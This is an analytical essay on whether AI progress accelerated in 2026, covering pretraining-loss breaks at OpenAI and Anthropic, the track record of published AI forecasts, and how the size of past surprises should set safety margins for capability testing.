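A total can start growing faster even if none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in company revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A trend line through record benchmark scores is even more sensitive to such shifts between companies, because it switches to a new company as soon as that company takes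 the lead.

The 13 records in Epoch AI's September table fit nostalgebraist's account fairly well. OpenAI set ten of them, and together they show no clear second break in late 2025. METR's view that factors other than AI contributed at that time also fits the account. nostalgebraist and METR agree on METR's main figure, a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace, but disagree on the cause and therefore on what to expect next. If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope. If AI is speeding up research, Anthropic's line should keep bending upwards as the models improve, and OpenAI's should bend too.

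### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark results reflect both pretraining and post-training, whereas pretraining loss reflects only pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about four and ten.

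That ratio is high partly because OpenAI made so little progress before the break. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If the slow period lasted three and a half years and the fast one nine months, the total fall in loss is about 0.19, or 0.046 a year on average. The recent pace is about three and a half times that average, which is half the headline ratio.

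GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. So the first part of the apparent sharp drop only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier. A history of only the lowest loss so far would show a sudden fall at GPT-4.5, then no progress for a year, and then a fast decline.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may make the earliest losses hard to compare with later ones. That change could affect the slope of the slow part of the history, but it came too early to cause a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the break.

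### Delayed scaling and a research backlog

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that mostly public information already explains the break. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding computing power, but neither showed in the loss. When OpenAI solved its problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and quickly train several larger models. About five or six months passed between the first of them and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a major training run takes three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping steps.

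The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort. The long flat stretch in the losses also fits this explanation, as does the early success of GPT-4.5, which showed that a larger model could reach a lower loss. gw treats the explanation as the default unless another explains the evidence better, without claiming it is certain. That seems fair for the timing of the break, but it is less clear that two years of ordinary research could account for the whole fall.

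Anthropic's history provides a partial test, because a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's reading, which is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

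A change at two companies in the same year suggests a common cause, such as AI helping with research or an improvement that both had discovered. The much sharper break at OpenAI suggests that something specific to OpenAI made the change there larger. But the two curves are weak evidence because they were measured on different datasets, and METR warns against comparing them directly.

### Loss and index scores can part ways

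If the ECI depended mainly on pretraining, a sevenfold change in how fast the loss fell should have shown up clearly in the index, but it did not. The best-fitting bend in the September records raises the slope by a factor of only 1.4 and fails the BIC test. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

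Pretraining loss and capability scores can differ widely in how much progress they show. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gain represents more than a year and a half of progress, almost none of which appears in the loss history. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

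METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes, and they think OpenAI's progress has come from different mixtures of this improvement and lower loss at different times. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

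If this is right, the index can rise steadily even when the causes of its rise change a lot. Suppose that before 2026 pretraining added 1 point a year to the index and post-training added 13. If pretraining then added 7 points a year and post-training also added 7, the index would still rise by 14. A forecaster with only the index would see no departure from the trend, although half the progress now came from pretraining. The trend could then change suddenly if post-training sped up again or the gains from pretraining ran out.

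### Data that would separate the explanations

Future results will separate some of the explanations without any new disclosure.

| Explanation | What later results should show |
|---|---|
| A one-off jump from larger models | New records run parallel to the old line |
| A backlog of research at OpenAI | Its loss falls more slowly once the backlog is used up |
| Reinforcement learning at scale, later at Anthropic | Anthropic's index scores keep to one new, steeper line |
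| AI speeding up research | Loss and index scores both improve ever faster, at several companies |

Given the detection times above, each of these patterns would take months to become clear. Developers could settle some of the questions sooner by publishing the training compute of each model in their loss histories. Suppose OpenAI's loss fell by 0.12 in 2026, and a scaling law fitted to its older training recipe predicts a fall of 0.08 from the extra compute alone. Delayed scaling would then explain two thirds of the improvement, and better methods would explain the rest. Losses for the same models on a second, larger collection of text would show whether the break depends on OpenAI's small dataset.

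The most useful figure in the dispute about Anthropic would be the amount of reinforcement learning behind each model. If it rose steeply just before the company's index scores sped up, as nostalgebraist's account implies, much less of the speedup would be left for AI assistance to explain. That account would be doubtful if there was no such rise. A developer could also give several generations of base models identical post-training and compare their index scores, which would show how many points a given fall in loss adds.

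None of these figures would show how much of the improvement in methods came from AI. Measuring this requires dated records of who or what proposed each change, and an estimate of how long people would have taken to find it without AI. Anthropic gave METR relevant interviews and internal data, but redacted much of that evidence from the report.

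## Comparing results with forecasts made in advance

To tell whether anyone expected a trend to change, we need forecasts that people wrote down before the result came in. Data on training compute and reinforcement learning may eventually explain why the trend changed, but not whether anyone expected it to.

### Scoring a recorded forecast

The most useful forecasts are probability distributions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the record score on a benchmark will be below 40% on a certain date, and a 90% chance that it will be below 60%. If the record turns out to be 60%, it falls at the 90th percentile of the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results at or above that percentile one time in ten, so one such result means little. Several such results on unrelated questions would show that the distributions were too low or too narrow.

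For a yes-or-no question, a common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Neither score shows whether a better forecast was possible. For that, the reviewer needs a mechanical baseline that anyone could have calculated at the time, such as a trend line or the assumption of no change. If m is the forecaster's median, ŷ the baseline prediction and y the result, the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed is

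1 − |y − m| / |y − ŷ|

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Comparing people's forecasts with a baseline separates results that surprised people from results that were hard to predict.

| | Baseline close | Baseline far off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters close | Expected | Forecasters used information that the baseline left out |
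| Forecasters far off | Predictable, but people missed it | Hard to predict by either route |

The spread of median forecasts in a survey shows how much respondents disagree, but it leaves out each person's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement and individual uncertainty contributed about equally to the total variation in expert forecasts. An interval based on disagreement alone would therefore need to be about 40% wider to account for both.

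The date of a review can also bias it. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast for December can be proved too low by October, but it can't be proved too high until December. Reviews written before the deadline will therefore overstate how often forecasts were too low.

### The first contests, on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best score on each would be as of 30 June 2022.

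| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. For MATH, the forecasters had put most of the probability on scores between 5% and 20%. The only result below its forecast was on the adversarial images, which test robustness rather than capability.

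The record on MATH stood at about 7% until Google published its Minerva model on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 too low.

On MATH, assuming no change would have given an error of 43 points. The forecasters reduced that error by only 13%, but they had almost no history to extend. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, in a 2023 article on the blog Planned Obsolescence, quote the researchers who created MATH, who had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Extending the trend in model size would therefore have missed Minerva's result too. The forecasters did better on MMLU, where they reduced the no-change error by 56%.

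The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the highest MATH score in 2026. Neither problem affected that forecast, and the score of 50.3% was already around its 75th percentile four years early.

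Forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts for June 2023, including one he had registered in July 2022. The MATH record of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on a high MMLU score. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that simply combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

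Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected a gain of about 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was 18. He had named most of the sources correctly but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but his mostly correct reasoning is some evidence that his accuracy wasn't just luck.

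### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields. Others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened.

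| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave every outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the full set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But a forecaster who underestimates AI progress in general will be too low on all four questions, so the four errors provide much less evidence than four independent errors would.

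Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions with known outcomes, most of them not about AI. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

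The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so their low AI forecasts did not come from a general reluctance to expect technological progress. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Surveys of AI researchers also show errors that vary by field. Cotra and Piper report that researchers surveyed in 2016 were fairly well calibrated overall, although they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. In a mid-2022 survey, researchers expected AI to take years to write a passable high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

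### Forecasts for 2025 from 421 people

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers in late 2024 to predict five benchmark records for the end of 2025. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with a baseline that assumes no change. The last column shows how much of that baseline's error the median forecast removed.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error removed |
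|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These starting values include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that later answers were generally more bullish. Some respondents had started from much lower records, such as 2% on FrontierMath and 55% on SWE-bench Verified. Measured from the 55% record, the SWE-bench forecast removed 73% of the no-change error instead of 23%. The median therefore combines forecasts made before and after a large surprise, which may partly explain why it was nearly perfect on FrontierMath.

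The survey's forecasts were good overall. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that some respondents had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending earlier scores, and that many expected companies to avoid publicising strong hacking abilities. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, partly because respondents expected developers to optimise for the benchmark. The faulty problems described earlier may have made that score impossible to reach.

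The RE-Bench result is approximate because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, so they probably hadn't considered that limit.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own assessments of the dangers its models posed.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
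|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average squared error on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the miss on biological and similar risks is informative. Respondents doubted that models could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with basic training. Such help was enough for a "high" rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. The group predicted benchmark scores well, but that did not help it predict the level of danger they implied. OpenAI also decides these ratings itself, so forecasters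 had to predict the company's judgement as well as its models' capabilities.

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the organisers' outdated starting value of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 figure at $6.4 billion. Applying the forecast growth rate to the corrected figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the shortfall.

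The respondents differed from typical AI researchers. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their success shows that some people expected the progress of 2025, but it doesn't show that the field did. Respondents who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

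### Forecasts that results overtook in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Results soon surpassed several of the experts' median forecasts.

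| Question | Asked in | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

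On FrontierMath, only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the public's median forecast for that year was 50%. Todd, a panel member, gave 97% for 2030 but 32% for the end of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the public's 2030 median in March 2026, before the test was corrected in June. On the corrected version it scored about 82%, above the experts' 2030 median. The correction accounts for only part of the gap between the forecasts and the results.

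Other people had expected much faster progress on the same test. By July 2025 at the latest, traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, a small play-money market, had put the chance of a score of at least 80% by the end of 2026 at 57%.

The LiveCodeBench Pro miss looks smaller when counted in problems instead of percentages. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on the post pointed out that the hard section has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the best earlier models had solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about 5% of the time. A record is also the best of several models' scores, which makes a lucky high score more likely. But Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight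 of 15 problems, far too many to attribute to luck. The two figures may come from different problem sets, since the benchmark changes its problems over time.

The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October considered that forecast on track.

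METR's published doubling time for the horizon is seven months for the trend since 2019 and three and a half months for 2025. The survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year. In that time, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 hours at the slower rate and 7.9 hours at the faster one. The experts' median forecast almost exactly matched the slower trend.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

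Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

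Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that 24 hours was no longer a plausible upper limit for the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then. She also calculated what different trend lines would have predicted in January.

| Doubling time | Based on | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
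|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 | 16 hours |
| 6 months | Her rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| 4 months | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Both of the faster trends gave values above her 80th percentile. She knew that progress might have sped up, but raised her median only from 20 hours to 24. She also started the calculation in January instead of November, when Opus 4.5 came out, so it left out more than a month of growth.

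Her revision relied partly on judgement. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four every time. METR may never be able to measure a horizon precisely enough to score the original forecast.

Her forecast of a broad index was closer. She expected the top ECI value to reach 169 by the end of the year, and it was 174 in November. Some of that difference may come from Epoch AI's new calculation method. She converted the 169 into a FrontierMath score of about 85%, then lowered it to 80% because progress tends to slow near the ceiling. This forecast, based on extending a trend line, was much nearer to the September score of 94% than the panel's forecasts were. But she had five more months of results than Todd did when he forecast 32%.

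In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed Planned Obsolescence's forecasts for ten specific tasks. Five tasks had been given an 80% chance of being done by AI during the year and five harder ones a 20% chance, so the expected total by the end of the year was five. By mid-August AI had beaten a full Pokémon game and solved every problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably produced a simple visual novel and, less clearly, mathematics good enough for a leading journal. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party, and an AI-planned wedding was still far off.

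Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Four of the ten milestones had been met with four and a half months left, which is ahead of schedule, but not dramatically. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on track. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favours AI.

### A famous open problem

The forecast that missed by the most years was about research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

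The LEAP panel came closer. In August and September 2025, its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove poor calibration. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

The experts' reasons, summarised in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), are more revealing than their median forecasts. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, that AI was still solving under 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that real breakthroughs need new concepts. Some also noted that nobody can receive the prize until two years after publication, although the question was about a solution, not the award.

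People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had predicted in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve a Millennium problem in 12 to 18 months. Other respondents had dismissed such remarks as corporate promotion. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it after 20 months.

Professional background probably made little difference. Of the 277 experts who answered that survey, 120 were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists or policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups across the panel's first three surveys. Limited effort may have mattered more. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which covered several unrelated subjects, and Todd describes his own answers as rushed.

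### Forecasts that ran fast

*2025 in AI predictions* collects several forecasts that expected progress too early. One AI commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the first as false and the second as mostly false. Yes-or-no scoring counts the Millennium forecast as a miss, but it was wrong by less than nine months, compared with 28 years for the researchers' median date.

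AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-documented forecast of fast AI progress. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. A scenario is a single path with no prediction interval, so the project scored it by pace, dividing actual progress by predicted progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of about 65% for 2025. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected to take a year would take about eighteen months.

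The result depends on the averaging method. The project first averaged within categories and then across them, because nearly half of its 15 measures were about computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

Its worst benchmark forecast, made when the record on SWE-bench Verified was 72%, was a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of one of the project's central forecasts, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had originally published, which contained an error.

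By late 2026 the comparison looked different. Todd estimates that events overall moved at 70–90% of the pace the scenario predicted, but notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even under their most aggressive model. This would be a clear surprise if the estimate is right, but the estimate depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which is much less certain than a benchmark score.

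AI 2027 was meant to describe the single most likely path, and its creators' median dates were later than the scenario's. A reader who treated it as a median forecast would judge it too harshly for predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

### Why the forecasts missed

The explanations fit different misses, and new training methods best explain the early ones. Minerva and o3 each raised a mathematics record severalfold in a single step, and nobody could have predicted either jump from earlier results. Forecasters and trend lines both missed, as they did on the ECI, where a trend line fitted to older models' scores predicted a score for GPT-5 that was nearly 19 points too low.

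That explanation works less well for 2026. The next four ECI records all fell within the 95% interval of the line through records up to December 2025, while results on individual tests were overtaking the panel's forecasts. At least until the middle of the year, much of what surprised the panel could have been predicted by extending that line.

The expectation that progress would return to its old pace explains the time-horizon forecasts almost exactly. Todd gives the same reason for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. This hedge was reasonable when the fast trend was a few months old, but much harder to justify in April 2026, after two years of faster progress.

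Todd also blames his habit of thinking in raw percentages instead of log-odds. This habit should produce forecasts that are too low when scores are near the floor and too high when they are near the ceiling. The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified fit that pattern. The habit can't explain the time-horizon errors, because hours have no ceiling and most people already think of time horizons as doubling.

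The Cybench forecast and many of the low forecasts for Millennium problems came from judging difficulty instead of extending trends. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century seems decades beyond a system that fails most hard test questions. But no trend line could have given a date for a Millennium solution either, because there was no earlier series of solutions to extend. Extending FrontierMath scores would have shown that AI was getting better at problems with known answers. Todd had extended them to 97% by 2030 but still gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he thought original insight might be much harder.

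Forecasters have also tended to correct for their latest mistake. Cotra was too optimistic about almost every benchmark in 2025, then too cautious about time horizons in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A few months later, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, several models in a row exceeded its author's expectations.

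The AI Futures Project's forecasters made a similar shift, expecting slower progress as 2025 went on and then faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier, and the November update moved them much earlier. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that each was too small, although this would happen by chance one time in four.

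A survey could test some of these explanations by randomly splitting respondents into three groups and showing one the record so far, another the slower trend line and the third the faster one, all on a log-odds scale. If forecasts from the two trend-line groups differed widely, the choice of trend would be the main source of error. If both groups' forecasts stayed close to those of the first group, respondents would be relying on something else, such as how hard the problems look.

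## Using the size of past surprises in safety planning

A developer that wants safeguards ready before its models become dangerous has to predict how much the models will improve between one test and the next. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic addressed this by promising to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra training compute. It also promised to test every three months, in case post-training or new tools had made a model more capable.

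Testing by effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes six months. If growth speeds up to 256-fold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase takes three months, so tests come twice as often without anyone having to notice the change. This works only for improvements that the measure includes, and a calculation from pretraining alone would have missed most of what reasoning models gained. The three-month rule covered such gains, but its interval stays fixed when progress speeds up.

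Anthropic's policy now centres on periodic Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are. It published the first two in February and August 2026, and also assesses major new models when it releases them. The policy still has capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a new assessment.

Governments have relied more on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually know their compute budget before training starts, so the rule can give early warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws of this kind largely assume that larger pretraining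 runs are the path to more advanced AI. Reasoning models weaken that assumption, because much of their ability comes from sources other than pretraining.

### Calculating the margin

A safety plan needs an action line, a level of ability below the dangerous one at which the developer must start preparing safeguards. The distance between the two levels is the safety margin. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the action line, the next test comes three months later, and the safeguards are ready two months after that. The margin has to cover five months of progress, plus an allowance for a result above the trend:

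M = b × (T + R) / 12 + k

Here b is the slope in points a year, T is the number of months between tests, R is the number of months needed to respond, and k is the allowance for the residual. Epoch AI puts the slope of the ECI at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. With an allowance of 3 points, the margin is

14 × 5/12 + 3 = 8.8

or about 9 points. If the slope doubles to 28 points a year, the margin has to be 14.7, or about 15.

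Suppose a developer had evidence that models become dangerous in some respect at an ECI of 185. The action line would be about 176 with the smaller margin and about 170 with the larger one. Claude Fable 5.2 is at 174, so whether the developer should already be preparing depends on which slope is right.

The nine-point margin can be checked against the records in Epoch AI's September table. In any five-month period that began after o1's release in December 2024, the record rose by at most 8.7 points, just within the margin. This test favors the margin, because the slope of 14 points a year used to set it comes from the same records. A planner in the summer of 2024 would have used the slope at the time, 2.3 points a year, to set a margin of 4 points, but the record rose by 12.7 points in the five months from 11 September 2024, the day before o1-mini came out.

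An allowance of 3 points also looks small compared with other surprises. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's own trend. Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above the line through the 13 earlier reasoning-model records, although revisions to the index may explain part of that. The upper end of Epoch AI's wider prediction interval for the same date was about 6 points above that line. With an allowance of 6 points, the margin at the current slope is about 12.

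### Noise and a change of slope

Noise adds roughly the same amount to the margin whether the response takes two months or ten, at least for forecasts this short, but the error from a wrong slope grows with every month of delay.

| Months between tests plus response | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 26.3 |

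The 13 records scatter around their line by 1.2 points. An undetected doubling of the slope adds 5.8 points in five months, almost five times as much. A developer that learns of the doubling can keep its nine-point margin by halving the time it takes to test and respond. If it does not learn of it, the margin is too small, and detecting the doubling from scores alone would usually take about three and a half months.

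A rough calculation shows how much this possibility matters. For a forecast five months ahead, the line through the 13 records has a predictive standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the slope is right, the chance of a residual above 3 points is about 3%. If the slope has doubled, the chance is about 96%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the slope has doubled without anyone noticing. The overall chance that the margin fails is then

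0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 96% ≈ 12%

So a one-in-ten chance of a new slope makes failure four times as likely. Bringing the chance of failure back to 3% would require raising the allowance from 3 points to about 6.6, for a total margin of about 12.

The 10% figure is a guess with some historical support. Epoch AI found one clear acceleration in its index, in 2024. One change in the 44 months from GPT-4's release to November 2026 is about a one-in-nine chance in any five-month period. A single event can't establish a rate, though, and if AI has begun to speed up AI research, changes of slope may become more common.

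### From an index to a dangerous ability

An index margin does not show how close a model is to any particular dangerous ability. Suppose a model counts as dangerous once it succeeds at half of a set of harmful tasks. If the set has WeirdML's slope of 0.08, a model nine index points below that threshold should already succeed at 33% of the tasks. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it should succeed at 13%, and with a slope of 0.5, at only 1%. A model nine points below the threshold could therefore already be useful to an attacker, or it could be almost useless until shortly before it became dangerous.

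A model can also be stronger in one area than it is overall. In September, Claude Fable 5.1's value for software engineering was three points above its general value, equal to the whole allowance in the first calculation. If the dangerous ability depends on software skills, such a model would use up the allowance even if general progress matched expectations. A single ability can also improve suddenly, as three-digit addition did between two sizes of GPT-3.

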